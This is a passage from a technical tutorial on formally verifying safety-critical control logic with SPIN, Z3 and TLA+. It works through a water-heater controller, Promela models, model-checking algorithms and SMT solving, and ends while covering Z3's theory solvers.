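# Verifying safety-critical control logic with SPIN, Z3 and TLA+, and how far the tools reach into neural-network components

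## Control logic and what it means to verify it

Control logic is the part of a program that decides which action a machine takes, given its inputs and current mode. It opens valves, gives trains permission to move, and switches pumps and heaters on and off. The logic is safety-critical when a wrong decision can injure people or wreck equipment. Some engineers check such logic by formal verification, in which they describe the system in a mathematical language and use a program to establish that the description has the properties they want. SPIN, Z3 and TLA+ are widely used for this.

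Formal verification began with handwritten proofs. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that even a short program could need a long proof, and that the method did not scale to large programs. In the early 1980s they helped found an alternative called model checking, in which a computer searches every possible behavior of a finite model of a system. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award for this work.

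### A heater with three modes

Consider a water heater with one heating element. Every second its controller takes a temperature reading, which is ok, high or critical, and acts according to its mode. A programmer has written these rules:

| Mode | Reading ok | Reading high | Reading critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stay in normal; the thermostat may switch the element on or off | Go to alarm; switch the element off | Go to shutdown |
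| Alarm | Return to normal | Stay in alarm | Go to shutdown |
| Shutdown | Stay in shutdown | Stay in shutdown | Stay in shutdown |

The heater starts in normal mode with the element off, and the element keeps its setting wherever the table does not mention it.

The state of a system is the values of all its variables, and the position of every task in its code, at one moment. This controller has a single task that starts from the beginning every second, so its state can be described by two variables, the mode, with three values, and the element, with two, giving six possible states. A transition is a step from one state to the next, for example from "normal, on" to "alarm, off" when the reading is high. The starting states and the permitted transitions together form a transition system. A model is a simplified formal description of a system that a tool can analyse, and it usually takes this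 form. Leslie Lamport, the creator of TLA+, calls the two parts the initial condition and the next-state relation in *A High-Level View of TLA+*. A run is any sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows permitted transitions.

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Here it might include "in shutdown mode the element is off". The programmer wants this to be an invariant, a condition that is true in every reachable state. A state is reachable if some run arrives at it.

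The condition is not an invariant under the rules above. Suppose the first reading is ok, the thermostat switches the element on, and the next reading is critical. The controller goes straight to shutdown but leaves the element on, because the programmer assumed that the heater always passes through the alarm mode first and put no instruction to switch the element off in that cell of the table. The sequence "normal, off", "normal, on", "shutdown, on" is a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run that violates the property. It also shows where the fault is, and Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples. Once the programmer adds "switch the element off" to the faulty cell, the heater can reach only four of the six states, and the condition holds in all four.

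### Safety and liveness

The heater's invariant is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. Real specifications of control logic often have this form. *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026) examines railway systems whose safety properties state that the program cannot give an authorization while an input is unsafe. It reports proofs of 25 of these properties, including four from the engineers who were designing the system.

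A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. For the heater one might require that every alarm eventually ends, either in a return to normal or in a shutdown. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact by treating a property as a set of infinite runs:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
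- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatsoever has some continuation that satisfies P.

The definitions determine what a counterexample looks like. A finite run is enough to refute a safety property, as the two steps to "shutdown, on" did. No finite run can refute the claim about alarms, since an alarm that has lasted ten hours may still end in the next second. The counterexample has to be an infinite run, and in a system with finitely many states, an infinite run must revisit a state. The heater has such a loop, in which the reading stays high and the controller stays in alarm for ever. To rule out this loop, the programmer can add a timer that forces a shutdown, or assume that the reading does not stay high for ever. Lamport uses the term "fairness property" for a condition on which steps must happen, as opposed to which may.

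Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of this type is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two together cover any requirement on individual runs. Engineers spend most of their effort on safety. Lamport observes that many check only invariants, and he considers errors in which a system does something wrong both more numerous and harder to find than errors in which it fails to act. Safety alone is a weak requirement, though, because a heater that starts in shutdown and never leaves it satisfies the invariant but heats no water. The same point appears in general form in the newsletter Computer Things.

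### What a test covers and what a proof covers

A tester who warms the water slowly will see the heater go from normal to alarm, where the element switches off, and then to shutdown. The faulty version passes this test every time. To find the error, the tester has to think of testing a reading that jumps from ok to critical while the element is on.

Even this small controller has too many possible sequences of readings to test them all. With one of three possible readings each second, twenty seconds of operation allow 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 different sequences, not counting the thermostat's choices. A test campaign can therefore only sample them. Verification instead examines each reachable combination of state and next reading, and with six states and three readings there are at most eighteen. When the search finds no new states, it has covered every run of every length. *Synchronous Signal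 Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes SPIN in the same way, as a tool that examines all reachable behaviours in a finite state space and then either produces a counterexample or establishes the property for all possible executions of the model.

Lamport holds that testing code is an ineffective way to find fundamental design errors, especially in concurrent systems, and that late repairs are usually patches that leave other instances of the problem in place. He bases this judgement on long experience and gives no measurements. Testing still has one clear advantage over proof, because it exercises the actual program, sensor and relay rather than a model of them.

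If the contacts of the heater's relay weld together, the element stays hot and the water boils, even though the variable in the model is "off" and the proof about the model is still correct. For a result to carry over to the system, the model must be faithful, by which Clarke and two colleagues mean that a checkable relation between system and model guarantees that whatever holds of the model holds of the system. Engineers can generate exact models of digital circuits from their descriptions. Software is harder, because someone must first define the exact meaning of the programming language. For hardware and software together, the three wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how to build faithful models at the same level of detail.

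The specification can be wrong too. Abrial's *Steam-Boiler Control Specification Problem*, a standard exercise, describes a control problem similar to the heater but larger. The program must keep the water level in a boiler between two limits, using four pumps and a five-second cycle. It has five modes: initialization, normal, degraded, rescue and emergency stop. If the water gauge breaks, the program switches from normal to rescue mode, where it estimates the water level from the steam flow and the state of the pumps. Most other faults switch it to degraded mode, and a communication failure stops it.

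Abrial warns that the text leaves some points unresolved, and one of them affects the central decision. The program works with an interval between the lowest and highest amounts of water the boiler might contain. It should open pumps if the whole interval lies below the normal range and close them if the whole interval lies above it. But the interval may extend from below the range to above it. Abrial prints a question mark for that case and suggests that the program might do nothing. A tool can prove that a controller follows this rule, or any other rule put in its place, but it cannot determine which rule is right. Tools can detect requirements that contradict each other, but Clarke and colleagues found no agreement even on what it would mean for a set of requirements to be complete.

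### State explosion, abstraction and soundness

A person can check six states on paper, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables and tasks. This is called state explosion. A controller with 20 binary variables has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, and one with 40 has more than a trillion. Similarly, n concurrent tasks with m states each can have up to mⁿ combined states.

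Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022), in *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, model a network of computers, or nodes, that send each other work and must detect when all of it is finished. Each node is either active or inactive, and they limit it to at most three waiting messages, so it has eight possible conditions. Four nodes therefore have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, and there is one further state in which the system has announced that it is finished. TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, counted all 4,097 states. With six nodes it counted 262,145, about 64 times as many.

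The number of possible states is an upper bound, and often far fewer are reachable. But unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method avoids state explosion in the worst case. Much of the research in model checking since the 1980s has sought ways to delay the explosion for the kinds of system that people build.

Abstraction, one of the most important of these ways, leaves detail out of a model so that it becomes small enough to check. The heater model already does this. A thermometer that measures from 0 to 120 degrees in tenths of a degree has 1,201 possible readings, which the model reduces to three. Clarke and colleagues state the conditions under which such a simplification is safe. The starting states of the detailed and abstract systems must correspond, every detailed transition must have an abstract counterpart, and corresponding states must match on the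 facts used in the property. The abstract system can then do everything the detailed one can, and perhaps more, so a property that holds for all runs of the abstract system also holds for all runs of the detailed one.

A property that fails in the abstract system may still hold in the concrete one, because the counterexample may use one of the extra runs. Such a counterexample is spurious. The heater's counterexample may be spurious, because the model leaves out the physics of water and lets any reading follow any other. A full tank cannot warm from ok to critical in a second, but a loose sensor wire can produce that jump. The error is real if the heater has to cope with broken sensors, which an engineer has to decide.

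A tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Abstraction that only adds behaviour preserves soundness but can cause false alarms. Leaving behaviour out is more dangerous, because a sound tool can then correctly prove a property of the model that does not hold for the real system. This can happen with the heater model, which omits the welded relay, and with the network model, which omits every run in which a fourth message waits at a node. A sound tool may also fail to reach a verdict, because it runs out of memory or returns "unknown".

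### Which tool for which question

Each tool is usually used for a different kind of question. SPIN is used to check the control flow of communicating tasks. Gerard Holzmann designed it for the interactions between processes, and its models leave out as much as possible of the computation inside each one (*The Model Checker SPIN*, 1997). Suppose one task in the heater stores the readings and another sets the element. The control task fetches the reading "ok", the sensor task then stores "critical", and the control task, acting on the old value, switches the element on. Each possible order of such steps is an interleaving, and SPIN searches the interleavings for one that breaks the specification.

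Z3 handles constraints on data. It is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true. The formula can involve numbers, bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits), arrays and similar data. Suppose the thermostat switches the element on when the temperature t is below s + 2, where s is the user's chosen temperature. To check whether the element can come on at 95 degrees or more, one uses the solver to search for values that satisfy both t < s + 2 and t ≥ 95. It can return s = 94, t = 95. If the program also limits s to 80, the solver finds that no such values exist, which proves that the rule cannot switch the element on at 95 degrees or more.

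TLA+ is a language for describing the design of concurrent systems before any code is written. For example, two controllers in separate cabinets might share one heater and exchange messages about which one is in charge. A designer can describe this protocol in TLA+ and use TLC to look for a state in which each controller has itself recorded as in charge. Lamport has retired, and according to his *My TLA+ Home Page*, the TLA+ Foundation is now responsible for the language.

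SPIN and TLA+ suit many of the same problems. Researchers have applied both approaches to Abrial's steam boiler. *Specifying and verifying the Steam Boiler Problem with SPIN* reports increasingly detailed models, with safety and liveness checks that account for device failures, while Leßke and Merz (1996), in *Steam boiler control specification problem*, specified the boiler in TLA, the logic on which TLA+ builds. People still use SPIN for distributed designs that would suit TLA+ equally well. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026), for example, examines how a system of communicating parts behaves when some of them fail. For such problems, the choice depends partly on notation, since SPIN's input language looks like a programming language and TLA+ looks like mathematics.

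Engineers can query Z3 directly, as with the thermostat, but it also serves as an engine inside other tools. Microsoft Research's *Z3* calls it a foundation for many of them, with uses ranging from program verification to checking compilers and networks. Apalache, a second checker for TLA+, translates a specification into constraints and passes them to Z3, whereas TLC enumerates states one by one. An engineer who writes only TLA+ may therefore depend on Z3 without writing any formulas for it.

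### Components that nobody wrote as rules

All the logic so far consists of rules that a person wrote, whereas a neural network computes its output using numbers that no programmer chose. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, most commonly ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the inputs are a temperature of 90 degrees and a rise of 3 degrees per minute. A unit with weights 0.5 and 2 and the constant −50 computes 45 + 6 − 50 = 1 and passes on 1. At 80 degrees with the same rise, the sum is −4 and the unit passes on 0. The results of one layer of units are the inputs of the next, and a last set of weighted sums gives the network's output, perhaps a power setting for the element. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs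 fit a large collection of examples. The finished network is an exact formula, but it contains no line that corresponds to "if the reading is critical, switch the element off". If it behaves that way, it does so through the combined effect of all its weights. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, describes a trade-off in which symbolic components, which work by explicit rules and logic, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components typically scale better.

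## How SPIN searches every interleaving of a controller's tasks

Control logic made of explicit rules can still go wrong when several tasks execute it at once, because the result may depend on which task takes the next step. SPIN looks for such errors in a model written in Promela (Process Meta Language). *Modelling with Promela*, part of the documentation for the real-time operating system RTEMS, describes Promela as a modelling language rather than a programming language, designed for concurrent threads that share data and take steps in an unpredictable order.

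### A controller in Promela

Here is the water heater, with its faulty shutdown rule, as two Promela processes:

```
mtype = { ok, high, critical, normal, alarm, shutdown };
chan reading = [1] of { mtype };      /* holds one message */
mtype mode = normal;
bool element = false;

active proctype sensor()
{
    do
    :: reading!ok
    :: reading!high
    :: reading!critical
    od
}

active proctype controller()
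{
    mtype r;
    do
    :: reading?r ->
        if
        :: r == critical -> mode = shutdown      /* the fault */
        :: mode == normal && r == ok -> element = true
        :: mode == normal && r == ok -> element = false
        :: mode == normal && r == high -> mode = alarm; element = false
        :: mode == alarm && r == ok -> mode = normal
        :: else -> skip
        fi;
        assert(mode != shutdown || !element)
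    od
}
```

Each `proctype` describes a process, which here represents one task. The processes communicate through a channel, a queue with a fixed capacity. `reading!ok` puts a message into the channel, and `reading?r` takes one out and stores it in `r`. A process waits at any statement it cannot yet execute, so the sensor waits while the channel is full and the controller waits while it is empty.

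Inside `if` and `do`, a double colon introduces each option, and the first statement of an option is its guard. A process may take any option whose guard can execute, and `do` repeats the choice forever. All three sensor guards can execute whenever the channel has room, so the model covers every possible sequence of readings. Two of the controller's options have the same guard because the thermostat may switch the element on or off.

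The `assert` statement reports an error if its condition is false. In the heater model, it fails on the same two-step counterexample as before, until the modeller adds `element = false` to the faulty option.

### Two valves and six interleavings

The heater's fault lies in a single task. Other faults exist only in the interleaving of two tasks. Suppose a plant controller keeps a count of open valves, and two tasks, A and B, each open one valve and add one to the count:

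```
byte open_valves = 0;

active [2] proctype valve()
{
    byte copy;
    copy = open_valves;           /* read  */
    open_valves = copy + 1        /* write */
}
```

Each task must read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders:

| First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | A writes | B reads | B writes | 2 |
| B reads | B writes | A reads | A writes | 2 |
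| A reads | B reads | A writes | B writes | 1 |
| A reads | B reads | B writes | A writes | 1 |
| B reads | A reads | A writes | B writes | 1 |
| B reads | A reads | B writes | A writes | 1 |

In four of the six interleavings, both tasks read zero and write one, so the controller loses an update. If one valve later closes and its task subtracts one, the count drops to zero while the other valve is still open.

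The steps of n tasks with k steps each could run in (nk)! orders if there were no constraints. But each task's k steps must keep their own order, so dividing by k! for each task gives the number of interleavings, (nk)!/(k!)ⁿ. That is 4!/(2!)² = 6 for the valves, 184,756 for two tasks of ten steps, and more than 5.5 trillion for three tasks of ten steps.

The model shows the error only because it reads and writes the count in separate statements. Promela treats each statement as one indivisible step, so a modeller who wrote `open_valves = open_valves + 1` would get a correct count every time, even if the real processor uses three instructions to load the value, add one and store the result.

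SPIN's basic manual discusses a similar race between two processes and removes it with the keyword `atomic`, which makes a group of statements indivisible. If each valve task reads and writes inside an `atomic` block, only two orders remain, and both produce the value two. This result applies to the plant only if the real program protects the same steps, for example with a lock. Holzmann leaves the user to show that such a grouping is justified and cannot hide errors.

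### The depth-first search

Different interleavings often pass through the same states. Once both valve tasks have read zero, for example, it no longer matters which of them read first. SPIN takes advantage of this by storing every state it reaches and continuing from each one only once. It generates a C program for the particular model, and this verifier works as follows:

1. Store the starting state and put it on a stack. The stack always holds the run that the search is currently following.
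2. From the state on top of the stack, execute one possible statement of one task that the search has not yet tried there.
3. If an assertion fails, stop and save the run on the stack as the counterexample.
4. If the resulting state is new, store it, put it on the stack and return to step 2. If the table already contains it, undo the statement and return to step 2.
5. When the top state has no untried statements left, remove it and go back to the state below. If no task could move there at all, and some task had not reached a permitted end, report a deadlock.
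6. When the stack is empty, the search has covered every reachable state.

SPIN uses a depth-first search. It works on the fly, meaning that the verifier builds the graph of states while searching it, so it can report an error long before the graph is complete.

The six interleavings of the valve tasks contain 24 steps in total. Ignoring how SPIN ends finished processes, a search that stores states finds 13 states and takes only 14 steps. The saving grows quickly. Two tasks that each execute ten fixed steps on their own variables have 184,756 interleavings but only 11 × 11 = 121 states.

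By default, SPIN's verifier does not follow a run beyond 10,000 steps, so a search can be incomplete even when there is enough memory. SPIN's verification guide advises raising this limit if the search reaches it.

Holzmann describes a concurrency error in a distributed operating system. A client process went to sleep when a resource was unavailable, and a server was supposed to wake it. The developers discovered that the client could sleep forever and proposed a fix. SPIN found the original error within seconds, then found that the fix did not remove it. After waking, the client checked the resource again without first retaking the lock that protected the check. The model had no more than 300 reachable states, yet Holzmann writes that such a problem can occupy the most experienced designers for weeks.

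### Properties of whole runs

An assertion tests one state at a time. To specify what must happen over a whole run, SPIN users write formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines ordinary statements about a state with operators about time:

- `[] p` means that p is true now and in every later state.
- `<> p` means that p is true now or in some later state.
- `p U q` means that q eventually becomes true, and p is true until then.

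The requirement that every alarm eventually ends becomes `[] ((mode == alarm) -> <> (mode != alarm))`, where the arrow means "implies". Only an infinite run can violate it, so SPIN must search a finite graph for infinite runs. Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper developed the theory for this search in the 1980s.

SPIN first negates the formula. The negation of the alarm requirement is `<> [] (mode == alarm)`, which describes the forbidden runs, those that enter alarm mode at some point and never leave it. SPIN then translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite state machine that reads infinite runs. It accepts a run if it can pass through one of its accepting states infinitely often while reading it. For the forbidden alarm runs, two states are enough:

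- In the state "waiting", the automaton can read any system state and remain in "waiting". If the mode is alarm, it can also move to "stuck".
- In the state "stuck", which is accepting, the automaton can continue only while the mode is alarm. If the mode changes, it has no move, and the search abandons that path.

The verifier next combines the automaton with the system. Each state of this product pairs a system state with an automaton state. In each step of the product, the automaton takes a step, which tests the current system state, and then one of the tasks takes a step. The property is false exactly when the product contains a reachable loop through an accepting state.

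SPIN looks for the loop with two nested depth-first searches. The outer search finds the reachable accepting states, and the inner search looks for a path from each one back to itself. In the heater example, the outer search reaches a state where the mode is alarm and the automaton is in "stuck". The inner search then follows the steps in which the sensor sends "high" and the controller receives it, which lead back to the same state. The counterexample is the path to this state followed by the loop.

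Negating the formula reduces the computation needed for the search. Checking the positive formula directly would require showing that every run of the system is permitted. With the negated formula, SPIN only has to show that the system has no forbidden run. It can drop a path as soon as the automaton has no move, so the search ends immediately if no forbidden run can begin.

Holzmann also reports how much time and memory the search needs. For safety properties, both grow in proportion to the number of reachable states. The nested search may visit every state twice but stores it once, with two extra bits, whereas the classical algorithm for finding loops would need 64 extra bits. The formula can multiply the running time by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of temporal operators it contains, although useful formulas rarely have more than two or three.

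Some loops occur only because one task never gets a turn. A user can exclude them with SPIN's weak fairness option, which requires a task that remains able to take a step to eventually take one. According to SPIN's release notes, the option can multiply the running time by 2 × (N + 1) for N processes. It would not exclude the heater's loop, because both tasks in that loop keep taking steps.

### Leaving out redundant interleavings

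Suppose that task A is about to set a private variable x, and task B a private variable y. Both orders lead to the same state, and neither task can detect which came first. Partial-order reduction uses this fact to follow only one of the two orders. In general, the search may follow one task's next statement and postpone the others if three conditions hold:

- The statement has the same effect whether it comes before or after anything that the other tasks could do in the meantime, and it neither enables nor blocks their steps.
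- It does not change any fact that the property mentions.
- The search does not postpone another task's step for ever by going round a loop.

SPIN identifies suitable statements before the search begins, so the reduction adds little work to the search itself. Modellers can help by declaring that only one process sends to, or receives from, a channel.

The property must also not depend on how many steps a condition remains true. "The valve closes in exactly the next step" fails this requirement because the reduction may have removed or moved the steps in between. "The valve eventually closes" meets it, as does every LTL formula that avoids the operator "next".

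The benefit of partial order reduction depends heavily on the model. In Holzmann's best case, a leader election algorithm for processes in a ring, the number of states grew linearly with the number of processes instead of exponentially. Savings of 10 to 90 percent in memory and time were more typical. *Local State Space Analysis to Assist Partial Order Reduction* (2020) compares SPIN's method with a new one on models of asynchronous circuits, and SPIN's method achieved no reduction for several designs. These circuits differ greatly from the software Holzmann designed SPIN for, but the results show that an engineer cannot count on the reduction to make a large model manageable.

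The reduction's soundness is also in question when it is combined with a property automaton. *Combining partial order reductions with on-the-fly model-checking* gives conditions for this combination and describes an extension of SPIN that implements it. Holzmann reported in 1997 that an independent proof in the theorem prover HOL had confirmed that the reduction preserves safety and liveness properties. But Siegel (2019), in *What's Wrong with On-the-Fly Partial Order Reduction*, found counterexamples to the standard combined algorithm, on which SPIN's reduction is based, and proposed a fix for a restricted class of automata. The fault does not affect a plain search for failed assertions, which uses no property automaton. For an important LTL property, an engineer can switch the reduction off and repeat the search if the full set of states fits in memory.

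### Bitstate hashing and the states it misses

The full set of states often does not fit in memory. SPIN can first compress the states without losing information, by storing each local state of a process once and referring to it by a short index number. In Holzmann's experience, this usually saves 60 to 80 percent of the memory and takes 10 to 20 percent more time.

Bitstate hashing, also called supertrace, saves far more memory because it does not store the states. The verifier keeps a long array of bits, all initially zero. For each state it reaches, two hash functions convert the state into two positions in the array. If at least one of the two bits is zero, the state is new, and the verifier sets both bits to one and continues from there. If both are already one, the verifier treats the state as visited and turns back, so it wrongly skips a new state if other states have already set both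 of its bits.

Dillinger and Manolios, in *Bloom Filters in Probabilistic Verification*, give a formula for the expected number of such mistakes. Consider a model with 10 million reachable states and SPIN's default array of m = 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 bits, which takes up 16 megabytes. After the verifier has entered i states, the probability that a particular bit is still zero is (1 − 1/m)²ⁱ, or approximately e^(−2i/m). The next new state therefore finds both of its bits set with a probability of about

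(1 − e^(−2i/m))².

This probability is 1.9 percent for the last of the 10 million states. Adding up the probabilities for all the states gives about 66,000 that the search wrongly skips. The search also misses any states it could have reached only through the skipped ones. Dillinger and Manolios allow for these by doubling the figure, a correction they describe as very rough, which gives about 133,000 missed states, or 1.3 percent of the total. A one-gigabyte array would reduce the estimate to about 36. If each state took 500 bytes, an exhaustive search would need five gigabytes for the states alone.

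Real losses can be larger than this estimate. *An analysis of bitstate hashing* (Holzmann, 1996) measured them on a data transfer protocol with 427,567 reachable states. For an array of about 27 megabytes, the formula predicts fewer than five missed states even after doubling, but the search missed 121, possibly because the formula assumes perfectly random and independent hash functions. With only 0.262 megabytes, less than 0.4 percent of the memory the exhaustive search needed, the method still reached 85.7 percent of the states.

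Any error that a bitstate search reports is real in the model, because the search follows only steps that the tasks can take, and it saves the complete run. But the search can miss errors in the states it skips. Even 99.9 percent coverage does not prove that there are no errors, since the heater's element might be on during shutdown in only one state out of millions, and the percentage doesn't show which states were skipped.

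SPIN reports a hash factor to indicate coverage, which is the number of bits in the array divided by the number of states reached. Holzmann advises trusting only results with a factor above 100, and the example with 16 megabytes has a factor of about 13. Repeating the search with different hash functions usually reaches some of the states missed before. This helps less if a state lies at the end of a single long path, because one collision anywhere on the path hides it. Using more hash functions in the same search can also help. For a test with 606,211 states and one megabyte, Dillinger and Manolios calculated that 11 functions were best, and a number close to that gave orders of magnitude fewer omissions than SPIN's two.

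SPIN's verification guide treats bitstate hashing as a last resort for models that are too large, or as a quick first search for errors. Using it as a first search carries no risk if an exhaustive search follows.

### What Promela leaves out

Every Promela model is finite. Each variable has a limited range, each process has a limited number of positions in its code, and each channel has a fixed capacity. Holzmann chose these restrictions because no general procedure can decide the properties of unbounded systems.

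The modeller must decide what happens when a bounded channel is full. By default the sender waits, as the heater's sensor does. A real sensor may keep measuring and overwrite or lose old readings, and SPIN has an option that discards messages sent to a full channel. A proof that assumes one of these behaviours may not hold for a system with another.

Promela also has no floating-point numbers. SPIN's *float(7)* (1997), a page of the language manual, suggests replacing a calculation with its possible outcomes. For example, a square root procedure can become a process that returns either "correct" or "incorrect", and SPIN then checks that the rest of the system can handle both answers. Even whole numbers need care, since a single 32-bit variable has 4,294,967,296 possible values. The manual index supplied with SPIN 6.4.9 still lists floating-point numbers and probabilities as deliberate omissions.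 Without probabilities, SPIN can check whether the heater can reach a dangerous state but can't calculate how likely that is.

Sometimes a few values are enough for a proof about any data. Holzmann wanted to show that a communication protocol neither loses nor reorders messages, whatever they contain. Wolper had proved that three values suffice for this. The model sends an endless series of white messages with one red and one blue message inserted at arbitrary points. If neither of these can disappear and blue can never overtake red, the protocol delivers any two messages in the right order. The argument works because the protocol's behaviour does not depend on the content of the messages. A thermostat's behaviour does depend on the temperatures it compares, so a modeller needs a separate justification for reducing them to ok, high and critical.

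Promela also has no clock. Its `timeout` condition becomes true only when no other statement in the system can execute, however long that might take in reality. SPIN's *realtime(7)* (1997) estimates that each clock variable could increase the time and memory for a search tenfold or more, and that useful timing constraints need at least two or three clocks. Because the model leaves time out, a property proved for all orders of steps holds at any speed of the tasks. But SPIN may report a run that the real timing rules out, and it has no direct way to express a requirement such as "the valve closes within two seconds". A modeller can count steps or clock ticks in an ordinary variable, but this adds states.

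Since SPIN 4.0, users have been able to embed C code in a model, and Holzmann's tool Modex can extract models from existing C programs. Embedded C lets a model use floating-point arithmetic and parts of the real controller, but SPIN still searches the same way. It runs the C code with specific values and stores the result in the next state. If the result can affect later decisions, each different value may lead to a separate state, and one 64-bit floating-point variable has 2⁶⁴ possible bit patterns.

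## How Z3 decides whether constraints can be satisfied

Z3 works on formulas, whereas SPIN works on individual states. For example, infinitely many temperatures satisfy the condition T ≥ 100, and Z3 can reason about all of them without listing each one.

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. "T > 85 and T < 90" is satisfiable, because T = 86 makes it true, while "T > 100 and T < 90" is unsatisfiable. A formula is valid if every choice of values makes it true, which means its negation is unsatisfiable. Because Z3 searches for a satisfying choice, an engineer who wants to prove that a safety property is valid gives Z3 the negated property. Any values that satisfy the negation are a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds for all inputs. The tutorial chapter *Propositional Logic* uses the same method to prove De Morgan's law.

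A solver for purely Boolean formulas would treat "T < 90" and "T > 100" as two unrelated statements that could both be true. In *Satisfiability modulo theories*, de Moura and Bjørner, two of Z3's creators, explain that a solver needs a supporting theory, in this case arithmetic, to capture what such statements mean. SMT is short for the article's title.

### An interlock in SMT-LIB

An interlock is a rule that blocks a dangerous action. Suppose the water heater is on if the temperature T is below 90 degrees or an operator has set an override, and that it must never be on at 100 degrees or more. SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, puts each operator before its arguments:

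```
(declare-const T Int)
(declare-const override Bool)
(declare-const heater Bool)

(assert (= heater (or (< T 90) override)))   ; the rule
(assert (and heater (>= T 100)))             ; the negated property
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Each `declare-const` line introduces an unknown for Z3 to assign a value, and each `assert` line adds a constraint. Z3 returns `sat` because the constraints hold when the override is set and T = 120. It may print a different temperature, since any value from 100 upwards satisfies the constraints. The counterexample shows that the override cancels the temperature limit altogether.

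To repair the rule, the engineer lets the override count only below 100 degrees:

```
(assert (= heater (or (< T 90) (and override (< T 100)))))
```

Z3 returns `unsat` when this line replaces the old rule, so the property holds for both settings of the override and every whole number T, including temperatures that no sensor could report.

Z3 can also return `unsat` because of a mistake in the constraints. If the engineer had added two contradictory assumptions about the sensor, no values could satisfy the constraints, and Z3 would return `unsat` for any property. To catch this, the engineer can remove the negated property and check that the remaining constraints are satisfiable.

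### Boolean search with clause learning

Z3's default engine combines a Boolean solver with a set of theory solvers. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, by Bjørner and Nachmanson, describes this design, called CDCL(T), for conflict-driven clause learning with theories. The Boolean solver assigns true or false to the comparisons in the constraints, and the theory solvers check whether any real numbers, bit-vectors or arrays satisfy that assignment.

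The Boolean solver works on clauses. A clause is a list of statements of which at least one must be true. One of the clauses in the repaired interlock is

heater is off, or T < 90, or T < 100.

The negated property requires the heater to be on and T to be at least 100. Only "T < 90" can still make the clause true, so the Boolean solver must set it to true. The arithmetic solver then finds that T cannot be both below 90 and at least 100. The solver reached this contradiction without guessing, so there are no alternatives to try and the formula is unsatisfiable.

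Most formulas require guesses. Bjørner and Nachmanson use the example "(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0". With whole numbers, one possible search is:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The formula requires x + y < 0 | x + y < 0 is true |
| Guess | x > 0 is true |
| Guess | y > 0 is true |
| The arithmetic solver finds a conflict | New clause: x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0 |
| Undo the last guess and apply the new clause | y > 0 is false |
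| The arithmetic solver finds suitable numbers | Satisfiable, for example with x = 1 and y = −2 |

The solver learns the new clause from the conflict and applies it for the rest of the search, whatever the truth values of the other statements. In a formula with 40 comparisons, a clause of two statements excludes a quarter of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations of truth values.

A conflict often involves statements that the solver derived instead of guessing. The solver then replaces each derived statement with the reasons for it, until it has a clause that shows which guess to reverse, which may be one made much earlier in the search. The arithmetic solver can also prevent some conflicts. Once x > 0 is true in the example, the arithmetic solver can deduce that y > 0 must be false and pass this to the Boolean solver before it guesses.

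Every learned clause must follow from the formula and the theories, so learning never removes a solution. The answer `unsat` depends on this condition.

### Solvers for numbers, bits and arrays

Linear arithmetic allows addition and multiplication by constants, but not the product of two variables. Z3 handles it with a form of the simplex method, which comes from mathematical optimisation. In the example above, Z3 introduces a variable s = x + y and keeps this equation throughout the search. The guesses change only the bounds on the variables. After both guesses, the bounds are x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and s ≤ −1. The first two bounds and the equation imply s ≥ 2, which contradicts the third. Because s ≤ −1 comes from the formula itself, the learned clause needs to mention only x and y.

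Simplex can return fractions where the formula requires whole numbers. Bjørner and Nachmanson list several methods that Z3 then applies:

- A divisibility test rules out equations such as 6x − 4y = 3, whose left side is always even.
- The cube test tightens the inequalities so far that rounding cannot break the original ones. For 3x + y ≤ 9 and 3y ≥ 2, Z3 solves 3x + y ≤ 7 and 3y ≥ 3.5, obtains x = 0 and y = 7/6, and rounds y to 1.
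- Branching turns a value such as x = 2.5 into a new choice for the Boolean solver, x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 3.
- A cut is an additional inequality that excludes the fractional solution but no whole-number solution.

Z3's `Int` type represents mathematical integers, which have no largest value. A processor's integers have a limited range, so an unsigned 8-bit counter goes from 255 back to 0. A proof that uses `Int` can therefore miss an overflow in the real controller. To account for overflow, engineers use bit-vectors, which Z3 translates into Boolean formulas, a step known as bit-blasting. *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, illustrates this step with the condition x + y ≥ 2 for two-bit numbers. The low bit of the sum is 1 if exactly one of the two low bits is 1, and there is a carry if both are. The high bit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of the two high bits and the carry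 are 1. The condition holds exactly when this high bit is 1. It fails for x = y = 2, because the sum 4 wraps around to 0.

Z3 reduces floating-point arithmetic to bit-vectors as well. A 64-bit floating-point variable becomes 64 Boolean variables, plus those that describe the calculations. The search takes exponential time in the worst case. Bit-blasting has worked well for 32-bit instructions, but Bjørner and Nachmanson report that it is less effective on programs that use 256-bit numbers.

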